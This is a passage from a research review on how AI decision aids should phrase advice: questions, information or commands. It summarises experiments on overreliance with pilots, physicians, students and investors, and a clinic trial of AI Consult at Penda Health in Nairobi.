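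Missing information cannot be the whole explanation, though, because another style also left the key fact out of the evidence, without asking anything, and still raised accuracy by 13 points. A style that added absurdities to the facts, such as describing the noble gases as "generous" and of high social standing, raised accuracy by 18 points, and step-by-step reasoning raised it by 22.

These rankings are tentative, and Sabouri and colleagues call the study exploratory. Each claim appeared in only one style, so a style with five easy claims would seem to work better than it does. A style could also have raised scores without improving judgement, by making people generally more doubtful. Of the 40 claims, 26 were false, so a person who answered "false" every time would have scored 65%, while participants averaged 56% before advice.

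In this experiment, participants became more confident after every style of advice, including styles that did not make them more accurate, such as questions. A doctor who gains confidence this way may defend a wrong order more firmly after an alert than before it.

Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. The style they ranked highest added distracting background to the facts and brought no significant gain. Many participants complained about the questions in their comments, and one wanted advice with "no questions after". Yet in the formal ranking, they rated the Socratic style about as highly as the plain statements.

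### Making people commit or wait

Neither experiment shows whether asking a question protects people when the AI is wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, studied that problem by changing when people saw the AI's advice instead of how it was worded. They borrowed the cognitive forcing function from medicine, where it means a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision. Examples include a checklist, a pause before a diagnosis, and a request to explicitly rule out an alternative.

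The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrate but tasted similar, choosing each time from about ten options. A simulated AI offered suggestions, some of them wrong. Buçinca and colleagues compared six arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
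| No AI | The picture and the two menus |
| Explanation | The AI's suggestion and its reasons, immediately |
| Uncertainty | The same, plus the AI's confidence when it was unsure |
| On demand | The suggestion and reasons only after clicking a button |
| Update | The suggestion and reasons only after making a first decision |
| Wait | The suggestion and reasons after a 30-second delay |

The last three are the cognitive forcing designs. Together they significantly reduced overreliance compared with the two designs that showed the explanation immediately, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions in cases where they would have chosen better alone.

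People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. They found those designs more difficult, and liked and trusted them less. The benefit was also larger, on average, for people with a high need for cognition, psychologists' term for how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. A hospital that introduced such a step might therefore frustrate all its doctors and help most those who were already inclined to stop and think.

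However it is worded, an error alert resembles the update arrangement because it comes after the doctor has made a choice. Doctors would lose the protection of committing first if the software suggested a drug before they had chosen one. The waiting arrangement is much harder to apply to error alerts. On the imaginary ward in the previous section, a 30-second wait for each of the 1,160 alerts would take almost ten hours of doctors' time, including more than eight hours on correct orders.

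Buçinca and colleagues were responding to the hope that explanations would cure overreliance on AI. They argued that people rarely work through each explanation, and instead take its presence as a general sign that the AI is competent. Language models have since made explanations far more fluent, but this has not solved the problem. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared a bare AI prediction with the same prediction plus an explanation from a language model. People relied on the AI more when they saw an explanation, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Their overall accuracy hardly changed. This was an exploratory analysis, but it is consistent with Buçinca and colleagues' argument.

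*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them judge the AI's reliability through explanations or statements of certainty. Designers can also combine the two. According to *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment by Li and colleagues added guided reflection to an AI's explanations in a diabetes prediction task, which reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. Explanations may therefore help more when something prompts people to think about them.

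To settle the matter for error alerts, an experiment would cross the wording used by Danry and colleagues with an AI that is sometimes wrong, as in the meal task, and count corrected errors and spoiled correct answers separately. Those two counts are f and g in the previous section's model. Danry and colleagues partly measured the first, and Buçinca and colleagues measured something close to the second, but for timing rather than wording.

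### Asking for the plan first

Asking people for their reasons as well as their choice is a more demanding form of commitment. Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, built two AI assistants for a simulated investment platform. RecommendAI listed funds to buy or sell when the user pressed a button. ExtendAI first asked the user to write down a plan and the reasons for it, then returned the user's text with comments inserted in bold, pointing out gaps such as two funds that overlapped. Reicherts and colleagues instructed ExtendAI not to recommend particular funds, though it occasionally did in early tests.

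ExtendAI used the critiquing approach that Perry Miller introduced for anaesthetic plans in the 1980s, but with a language model (GPT-4o) that can read free text. In this report's terms, ExtendAI asked and then informed, whereas RecommendAI told.

The 21 participants invested on behalf of an imaginary cautious 40-year-old who wanted a diversified portfolio. Most had several years' experience with such funds. Each built a portfolio without help, then revised it twice, once with each assistant, in random order.

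| Measure | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the decision | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Funds examined, out of 31 | 19.7 | 12.9 |
| Countries added to the portfolio | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Said the AI gave them new insights | 52% | 67% |
| Found the AI helpful | 81% | 71% |
| Confident before seeing the result | 67% | 86% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 67% | 43% |

ExtendAI took twice as long as RecommendAI, almost entirely because participants spent an average of 8.4 minutes writing the plan. Portfolios were slightly more diverse across countries with ExtendAI and slightly better balanced across industries with RecommendAI. These differences were small compared with the variation between participants. The standard deviation for countries added was 5.9 with ExtendAI, so the difference of 0.7 between the tools could easily be chance. Reicherts and colleagues treated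 the study as exploratory and reported only descriptive statistics.

The last two rows show that with RecommendAI, 18 of the 21 people were confident in their decision, but only 9 were satisfied once they saw how it had turned out. With ExtendAI, 14 were confident and 14 were satisfied. The tools differ by only four people on confidence and five on satisfaction, which is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if recommendations make people feel sure without giving them reasons they can stand by later. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), which discusses the same experiment, adds that participants tended to blame RecommendAI for disappointing results and seemed to feel more ownership of the decisions they made with ExtendAI.

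Participants were evenly split on whether they preferred recommendations or critiques of their own plans. Some liked recommendations because they offered ideas the participants would not have had, and critiques are a poor source of such ideas. Likewise, if a doctor has overlooked a better antibiotic, an error alert that comments on the reasons for choosing penicillin may never mention it.

Eight minutes of writing is reasonable before investing 10,000 dollars but far too long before prescribing a routine antibiotic. The method suits decisions that are rare, complicated and open to several good answers. The investment task had no correct portfolio, so the experiment cannot show how often either assistant would have caught a definite mistake.

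### Ten kinds of question

Experimenters and designers both have to decide which questions an AI should ask. Fischer and colleagues list ten types of question for people who make decisions with a machine's help. They combined a teachers' scheme of Socratic questions with a bank of more than 50 questions that users commonly ask about AI systems. The bank was meant to help designers choose explanations for users, but Fischer and colleagues turned the content of those explanations into questions for the user. For example, instead of explaining that age was the decisive factor, the AI would ask whether age is relevant in this case.

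The examples below illustrate each type with a program that has flagged the penicillin order and suggested another drug. The wording is not Fischer and colleagues'.

| What the question concerns | Example |
|---|---|
| Information about the case | "What was the reaction, and how long ago did it happen?" |
| Relevance of the data | "How much does a childhood rash matter for this order?" |
| The data behind the system | "Did the system learn from patients like this one?" |
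| The step from data to recommendation | "Does it follow from this entry that penicillin is unsafe?" |
| Alternatives | "Which other drugs would treat this infection?" |
| The doctor's own assumptions | "Why do you assume that the entry is out of date?" |
| What the patient wants | "Would the patient agree to an allergy test first?" |
| Consequences | "What are the risks of the second-choice drug?" |
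| Changes that could open up an option | "Could a supervised test dose make penicillin possible?" |
| How the system behaves | "Would the alert still appear if the reaction had been nausea?" |

The types of question differ in who can answer them. A doctor can find out about the reaction, the alternatives and the patient's wishes, but few doctors could say what data a system learned from or how it would treat a slightly different record unless the software supplied that information with the question. The Nike and ASICS result gives designers good reason to avoid questions that most users cannot answer.

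To check the list, Fischer and colleagues showed two versions to an orthopaedic surgeon and an orthopaedic researcher, in half-hour online meetings, and the final one to three education researchers. They also presented it to a research group of 12. The surgeon and the orthopaedic researcher thought the questions could help doctors re-examine first impressions, especially after a day of similar-looking patients, and saw no obvious type missing. They also said questions should help and not irritate. One member of the research group said the sample questions for schools were very close to what teachers already ask themselves.

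These conversations suggest that the list is complete and appeals to experts. Nobody used the questions to make a decision, so there is no evidence yet on whether any of the ten types helps people catch errors, or which type helps most. The remark about teachers could even count against the idea, because a question that people already ask themselves would take up time without helping them.

Fischer and colleagues advised against letting language models write the questions, since these could be irrelevant or unreliable, and recommended that designers write them with experts in the field. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that does use a language model for this. The system, MAIKE, is a chatbot for school essays in which the model analyses the student's argument and drafts eight questions about its weaknesses. A separate step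 then selects one, first by its relevance to a weakness and then by whether the student can answer it without outside research, which was not possible with the ASICS question.

Later evidence better supports another of their warnings, that a question can steer a person towards a bad decision. *Beyond argumentation* reports that Socratic conversations with an AI made people's political views more moderate, most of all on abortion. The change came mainly from people who had not been very confident at the start. Analysis of the transcripts showed that participants considered more points of view, but their arguments did not improve. They felt as much in control as people in the other conditions did. People may disagree about whether moderation is welcome, but the experiment shows that questions can change the views of people who do not feel pushed. If the software wrongly flags a correct order,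 an unsure junior doctor is probably the person most likely to change it.

One result suggests that people can resist a leading question once they notice it. Sabouri and colleagues tested a style of advice designed to mislead. For the false claim that the series *How I Met Your Mother* is set in Los Angeles, participants read that its producers worked there and were asked whether they wouldn't film there too. Accuracy still rose a little after such advice, and one participant said the question seemed to be trying to confuse them, a sign that would be missing from an honest but mistaken alert.

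### Reflection prompts before programming hints

Programming courses are closer to the case of flagged errors, because the student has written code that does not work and the software has detected this. In *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff*, Choi, Phung and colleagues (2025) ran two randomised trials in an online master's course at the University of Michigan. Students who were stuck could press a button for a hint, which GPT-4 wrote after comparing their program with a repaired version. The trials varied what students had to think about around the hint.

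In the first trial, with 33 active students, one group answered a question before each hint, another answered one after each hint, and a third got only hints. The questions asked students to plan their steps, connect the problem with course topics or consider another approach. In the second trial, all 64 active students got a question before the hint. Of these, 37 got a single open prompt, "what do you think is a possible bug in the program?" The other 27 got this prompt and two more questions, about how the bug affected the program and how to fix it.

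Students wrote better reflections when the question came before the hint, when it asked for a plan and when it was more specific, but in each case they were less satisfied with the hints. Immediate performance did not differ between the groups. Choi and colleagues measured performance partly by whether the next submission after a hint solved the problem, which is close to what a code reviewer wants from an alert.

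The gain in reflection is partly due to how reflection was measured. In the second trial, coders gave credit when a student described the error, explained its cause or suggested a remedy. Only the specific prompt explicitly asked for a remedy, so answers to it would be expected to score higher.

In the first trial, students may have been less satisfied because the software asked what they were stuck on but did not pass their answers to the model that wrote the hints. Choi and colleagues noticed that some hints did not address the students' stated concern, and they fixed this for the second trial. The more specific prompt was still associated with lower satisfaction, so the unused answers can't explain all of the loss. Students may also judge a hint more harshly after they have thought about the problem, or find that it repeats what they have just worked out.

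The trials had too few students to detect anything but a large difference in performance, and nearly everyone reached full marks on most assignments by the deadline. The trials also had no later test of what students had learned. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which students who reflected after programming assignments did better on both immediate and delayed tests. If questions mainly help later, they make more sense for a trainee who will write similar code for years than for a doctor whose patient needs the right drug today.

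### Questions in place of corrections

Software can help students improve their writing without correcting it. Favero and colleagues summarise a study by Wang of an assistant that only asked questions about essays by second-language students. Compared with students who received ordinary feedback from teachers and classmates, those who used the assistant improved more in their use of evidence and handling of counterarguments, but no more in how they stated their position. The questions came from a fixed bank, so the assistant could help somewhat without analysing each essay deeply. Because the study compared the assistant with human feedback, it doesn't show how the same assistant would have done if it had stated the problems instead.

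In their own experiment, Favero and colleagues made a closer comparison. They gave 65 secondary-school students either MAIKE or a general educational chatbot with the same language model and interface. Both had a thinking mode and a writing mode. In thinking mode, MAIKE questions students about one weakness at a time and asks them to clarify and justify what they mean. In writing mode, it helps them plan a revision but never supplies text for the essay.

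About 40% of the students improved their essay scores. Favero and colleagues report that MAIKE's advantage was in how students worked. With MAIKE, 56% of students' dialogue was about ideas, compared with 44% with the other chatbot, and they moved back and forth more between discussing and editing. Favero and colleagues call the comparison exploratory because the sample was small.

People can ignore a correction as easily as a question. Favero and colleagues cite an analysis of logs from more than 14,000 students, about half of whom made no revisions after receiving AI feedback. The previous section's figure of 90% of real errors corrected when the AI tells people about them would be far too high for these students.

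Students whose revisions took up ideas from the dialogue tended to gain more marks. Keener students may both use more of these ideas and improve more anyway, so the link does not prove that the dialogue caused the gain. With an error alert, the equivalent step is changing the order, and the doctor only has to reopen it to do that. But if the software asks about the patient's last reaction and closes the box when the doctor types "collapse", the penicillin order still stands even though the doctor answered correctly.

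## Flight simulators and patient cases that compare information with commands

Researchers have also tested pilots and doctors on problems from their own work. Two of these experiments, one with pilots and one with trauma clinicians, compare giving people information with telling them what to do. The others examine how people use a machine's advice or information, but don't compare the two. None compares a question with an instruction, so they provide only indirect evidence about asking. They do measure how professionals respond when the machine is wrong, which most of the experiments on questions did not.

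### Status and command displays for ice

Sarter and Schroeder published a direct comparison of status and command displays in 2001. They had 27 commercial pilots each fly 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), which Sarter co-wrote, gives the details. Ice formed on the wings in eight approaches and on the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the tail, in another eight, while the remaining four had no ice. The simulator shook the airframe or the controls as real ice would.

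Ice can make the wing or the tailplane stall, meaning air stops flowing smoothly over it and it loses lift. The two stalls need nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other makes the problem worse. After a wing stall the pilot lowers the nose, and after a tailplane stall the pilot pulls the nose up and retracts the flaps.

Nine pilots flew without any aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and the other nine had a command display that showed how to respond. Each display was right 70% of the time.

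| Information | Approaches that ended in a stall |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Right | 18% |
| Wrong | 89% |

The figures for right and wrong information combine the two displays. Each display helped pilots when its information was right but left them worse off than no aid when it was wrong. Wrong information did more harm on the command display than on the status display, and was especially harmful when the pilot was unfamiliar with the type of icing.

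A likely reason for the difference between the displays is that a command spares the pilot from working out what to do. With a status display, the pilot has to choose an action based on the diagnosis, and may notice while doing so that the shaking does not fit. But a status display can also mislead, because a pilot who believes a wrong diagnosis will choose the response that fits it. Pilots also had few ways to check the diagnosis. In a survey of 386 regional airline pilots that Bragg and colleagues describe, 93% said they mainly detected ice by looking for it, but pilots cannot always see the tailplane.

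If an aid were right 70% of the time, pilots using it would stall in about 39% of approaches (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), compared with 30% without one. It would have to be right about 83% of the time to bring the stall rate down to 30%. This estimate is rough because it pools the displays and assumes that pilots would react to a more reliable aid in the same way. A command display would presumably need to be right more than 83% of the time, and a status display less often.

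Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be better in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues make an exception for urgent problems, such as a stall, where a command may be better even if it is sometimes wrong. They prefer a status display when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or the pilot has more time. These rules can conflict when a pilot stalls on approach, because having only seconds to act favors a command, but the risk that the wrong recovery may be fatal favors a status display.

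The experiment had only nine pilots in each group, so it shows the direction of these effects more reliably than their size. The aid reported on the aircraft rather than flagging a mistake the pilot had already made. It did not ask any group a question, although it could have asked the obvious one, "Do you feel the shaking in the controls or in the airframe?" The pilot could have answered by feel, and the answer would have given the aid evidence about where the ice was.

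### Telling pilots how sure the system is

A pilot who knows only that an aid is right 70% of the time cannot tell which advice to reject. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a remedy with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an icing aid. All the pilots knew the aid's overall reliability, and half also saw how confident the aid was at each moment.

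Pilots with the updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. Reversing matters because a pilot who follows wrong advice can still recover if they notice soon enough that the aircraft is not responding as expected.

An example with invented reliabilities shows how much this information could help. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time on half of the approaches and 45% of the time on the other half, for an average of 70%. If pilots follow it only when its confidence is high and otherwise fly as they would without an aid, the stall rates from the earlier experiment imply stalls in about 26% of approaches, compared with 39% if they always follow the aid and 30% if they never do.

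The confidence display shows pilots how reliable the advice is meant to be, so a designer can add it to a command. It helps only if the stated confidence is accurate. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, showing the AI's uncertainty was one of the simpler designs that led to more overreliance than making people commit or wait. The pilots had more experience and could feel within seconds whether a response was working, while doctors may wait days to learn whether a drug is working.

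### Trauma decisions against the clock

Status and command displays have counterparts in medicine. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested an AI aid for emergency teams that treat badly injured children. They recruited 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other clinicians from six American hospital systems, and analysed the decisions of 34, excluding one who had trouble with the videos.

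Each participant heard spoken reports on 12 patients, based on real cases in which the right treatment was hard to judge. For each patient they had to decide on several treatments, and Mastrianni and colleagues analysed the decisions about a blood transfusion and brain surgery. Each report lasted about a minute and a half, and participants had 30 more seconds to finish their decisions.

Three of the cases had no AI. In another three, the screen summarised the patient's state as the report went on, highlighting abnormal findings and changes in vital signs. The other six had the same summary, followed at the end of the report by an estimate of the patient's risk and a recommendation on each of the two treatments. Of the 12 recommendations, nine were right and three were wrong. The comparison was therefore between information alone and information followed by recommendations.

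With the summary and the recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With the summary alone, they were 1.26 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance (0.79 to 1.98). The direct comparison between the two kinds of help was not significant either (odds ratio 1.44, 0.96 to 2.14), so these results do not establish that telling people what to do worked better than only informing them. Neither kind of help changed how long people took to decide.

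Another reason for caution is that participants settled most of their answers while the report was still playing, before any recommendation appeared on the screen.

| Help | Accuracy of final answers chosen during the report | Accuracy of final answers chosen after it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 55% |
| Summary | 55% | 65% |
| Summary, then recommendation | 64% | 68% |

The last two groups of cases had the same kind of help until the report ended, yet accuracy already differed by nine percentage points. The recommendations can explain only a little of this gap. When participants corrected an early answer after seeing a recommendation, the answer moved from the middle column to the right-hand one, which made the remaining early answers look more accurate. But participants corrected only 16 answers at that stage. Much of the apparent benefit of recommendations may therefore come from chance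 or differences between the cases.

Recommendations usually did not change answers that participants had already chosen. When participants had chosen a wrong answer and then saw a right recommendation, they switched in 15 of 66 cases. When they had chosen a right answer and then saw a wrong recommendation, they gave up their answer in 2 of 31. These shares correspond to an f of 0.23 and a g of 0.06 in the model of an alert's value, far below the 0.9 and 0.6 assumed for telling. People who had not yet decided were probably easier to sway. Of the 12 answers that participants first chose after seeing a wrong recommendation, six agreed with it.

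So an instruction that follows a person's decision may have effects that questions have in the model. An emergency physician with 39 years' experience said that a conflicting recommendation "made me step back and consider why the AI was recommending something", and found this useful even if the AI was wrong. An error alert also comes after the person's decision, so a mild recommendation in one could prompt some experts to think again.

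Other participants were less comfortable. A surgeon with 22 years' experience called it "discomfiting" to receive a recommendation that differed from their own decision, because it led to second-guessing. The surgeon trusted colleagues because their training was familiar, but did not have that reason to trust the AI. Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them.

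Junior doctors disagreed about how hard it would be to go against the AI. A surgical resident with two years' experience felt like a pupil of the system. In a real emergency, the resident said, they might be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" because they would assume its training reflected the best standard of care. A resident with one year's experience thought it would be difficult but possible, because doctors already learn to weigh test results against their own judgement. These comments come from only a few individuals, and in the statistical analysis, being in training had no significant effect on accuracy.

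Participants worried much less about the summaries, which one resident expected to be "pretty objective". Mastrianni and colleagues warn that a summary can also mislead by emphasising the wrong finding or leaving one out. Their display did not show which examinations the team had yet to do. They suggest listing the missing information, and a question such as "Has anyone checked the abdomen?" would fit naturally there.

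The system's recommendations also have to be timed well, a problem that a flight simulator can hide. An early recommendation can stop a team from preparing the wrong treatment. Waiting for more information makes the recommendation more likely to be right, but it may then arrive after the team has decided. Mastrianni and colleagues cite a study by Swaroop and colleagues in which laypeople under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own decision. Showing the recommendation first saves time, but people then no longer make an initial judgement independently of the AI.

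### Right advice, wrong advice and citations

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured more precisely how physicians respond to right and wrong advice. They gave 46 physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook, then uses a language model to write an answer with citations. After reading the cited passages and rating whether each one supported CORA's answer, the physicians could keep or change their own.

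Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the gain may come from looking at the question a second time.

Chanda and colleagues used two measures to separate good reliance from bad, both of which would ideally be 100%. Physicians adopted CORA's answer in 64.3% of the decisions where they were wrong and CORA was right. They kept their own answer in 64.6% of the decisions where they were right and CORA was wrong.

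Physicians responded very differently depending on whether CORA's citations looked convincing, a difference the averages don't show. When they judged that at least one passage supported CORA's answer, they adopted right advice 76.9% of the time, compared with 34.0% when no passage seemed to support it. But they resisted wrong advice only 34.8% of the time when a passage seemed to support it, compared with 92.0% when none did. The table restates these results as errors corrected and right answers lost, next to the trauma results.

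| Situation | Corrected a wrong answer after right advice | Gave up a right answer after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trauma recommendations | 15 of 66 (23%) | 2 of 31 (6%) |
| CORA, no citation seemed to support it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| CORA, all answers | 110 of 171 (64%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |
| CORA, a citation seemed to support it | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but both percentages rise down the table, so whatever made people accept more good corrections also made them accept more bad ones. When a correction came with a citation that appeared to support it, the figures were close to the model's assumptions for telling.

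Trusting the citations was sensible on average. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians who rated it found at least one supportive passage, and on 65.8% of the others. The danger came from passages that covered the right disease or drug but didn't establish the answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems distinguish sources that prove an answer from those that only match its subject, warn users when the search found little, and require an explicit check before a user changes an answer.

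The figure of 15 out of 23 is imprecise because CORA was rarely wrong when the physician was right. Chanda and colleagues also did not vary the citations experimentally. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to find support for CORA's. An experiment that attached good, irrelevant or no citations to right and wrong answers would show how much the citations themselves contribute.

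Before making a final decision, physicians had to rate whether each passage contained enough information to support the answer. This step was itself a question, close to the one Fischer and colleagues propose about the step from data to recommendation. Physicians still followed wrong answers whose citations looked convincing. No group skipped the ratings, so it is unclear whether the question helped or hurt.

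CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians did slightly worse with its help than they would have by copying it every time. At least one of the two answers, the physician's first or CORA's, was right in 94% of the decisions, so always choosing the right one when they differed would have raised accuracy to 94%.

The result would also look worse for many error alerts, because they are less accurate than CORA. When only CORA or the physician was right, it was CORA 78% of the time. A penicillin alert might be right only 10% of the time. If doctors responded to it as these physicians responded to CORA, 100 alerts would lead them to correct about 6 errors and change about 32 correct orders. Doctors would probably grow more sceptical of such an alert, but then they would also correct fewer real errors.

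CORA used Llama-4 Scout, a model that a hospital can run on its own computers, to generate its answers. Stronger models make fewer mistakes on such questions, which raises the average benefit. But whether doctors catch the remaining mistakes depends on how convincing those mistakes look.

### Explanations, experience and training

Like citations, explanations written by the AI can help people when the AI is right and mislead them when it is wrong. In an experiment by Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong, for a net gain of about 3.3 points. If the two effects stayed the same, explanations would lower overall accuracy when the AI was right less than 44% of the time. The students treated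 an AI that gave explanations as 15.2 points more accurate than it was.

Experience seems to offer some protection against bad AI advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to the wrong advice more than experienced physicians did. In the dermatology results, qualified physicians often gave up right answers, but that figure covers only decisions in which the physician had been right and the AI wrong. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because overall accuracy can stay level while people change some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

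Training doctors in how AI works may not protect them from its errors. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* recruited doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Both groups diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for one group the researchers deliberately added errors to the recommendations for three of the cases. According to Chanda and colleagues, the flawed recommendations reduced accuracy despite the training.

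### When the wrong information is only a label

Information from software can mislead professionals even when the software recommends nothing. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. The physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as not very sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

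The patients' labels had no bearing on whether they recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug did nothing, and 70% recovered with or without it. Physicians then rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating.

| | Drug works equally for all | Drug does nothing |
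|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians withheld a useful drug from many patients because of a false label. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others. In the second experiment, the physicians believed the labels and also judged that a useless drug worked moderately well.

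Following a label makes it harder to discover that the label is wrong. In the second experiment, a typical physician treated all but six or seven of the "highly sensitive" patients, and so had little chance to see that people recovered just as often without the drug. But the shortage of untreated patients can't fully explain the result, because the same physician left about 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated, of whom about 13 would recover, and still rated the drug at 47 for that group.

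Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier study of internet users without medical training. The physicians averaged 13 years' experience in the first experiment and 11 in the second, but they could not apply that experience because the disease and drug were fictional. This may help explain why the physicians in the Columbia article were steadier. It also fits the icing experiment, where wrong information did the most harm in unfamiliar conditions. Expertise may protect people mainly when they know enough about a case to notice that the machine's output does not fit it.

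The physicians may also have deferred to the classification because doctors learn to follow established ones unless they have a strong reason not to, and the instructions did not suggest that this one was experimental. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it could have been reasonable at the start, but argue that the recoveries should have changed the physicians' ratings by the end. In the first experiment, how reliable the physicians thought the AI was did not significantly predict how often they gave the drug, so asking staff whether they trust a system may not show how far they follow it.

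The experiments had no group without labels and no group that received the command "treat" or "do not treat", so they cannot show whether informing did less harm than telling would have. A question halfway through, such as "How many of the patients you left untreated have recovered?", could have directed the physicians to evidence they had seen on the screen, one patient at a time, but neglected.

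## Randomised trials in clinics and on social media

Randomised trials in working clinics measure what clinicians do with real patients, who may be harmed if an alert is wrong or the clinician ignores a correct one. Researchers have run two such studies of AI Consult, a program that checks clinicians' work at Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has trained for about three years and often has no senior colleague to consult.

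### Green, yellow and red alerts

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda arrived at the design. In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get feedback. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often did nothing about feedback that was correct. The second version, from January 2025, checks every visit automatically. Each time the clinician moves on from an important part of the record, such as the notes, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends what they have written so far to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.

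| Colour | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A ringing bell | Nothing; the message stays closed unless they open it |
| Red | Possible danger to the patient | A pop-up | View and acknowledge it, then change or keep the decision |

A red alert is a soft stop whose text explains the problem and then tells the clinician what to do. In one case, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole to a 17-month-old with diarrhoea. The alert stated that the drug was not indicated because nobody had identified an infection it treats, and then recommended stopping it. The clinician removed the drug.

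Some of the instructions are only to examine the patient. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer, thought he had a cold until she saw a yellow box with an instruction to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. An instruction like this leaves the conclusion to the clinician, much as the question "Have you listened to the heart?" would.

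Penda adjusted the alerts many times to limit alert fatigue. It relaxed the threshold for red alerts about gaps in the patient's history because, in early tests, they appeared so often that acting on all of them would have changed how the clinics worked. Because of a programming fault, acknowledging one red alert could also set off a check of half-written notes, which then produced another red alert. Penda considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back.

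### The 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, then graded the records of 5,666 visits.

The table gives results for the main period, which began on 1 March, and for the month before. The error rates can be calculated from the relative reductions that Korom and colleagues report and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

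| Part of the visit | Errors without AI | Errors with AI | Relative reduction | Reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

The physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits when clinicians had AI Consult. But when two physicians graded the same visit, their agreement about what counted as an error was only modestly better than chance. They graded written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, which may have made the same care look better. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

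In the first month, clinicians with the tool acted on few of its warnings. Korom and colleagues tracked the share of visits that ended with at least one red alert unresolved. It started at 35% to 40% in both groups, although only one group could see the alerts. Penda then began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained and promoted the tool, managers coached clinicians who rarely acted on its alerts, and each clinician learned how their share of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. The share fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group.

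Active deployment probably explains part of this change, but Penda also made the software faster during the first month. Alerts had been arriving too slowly to be useful, and engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Because every clinician with AI Consult got both the faster software and the coaching, the study cannot separate their effects.

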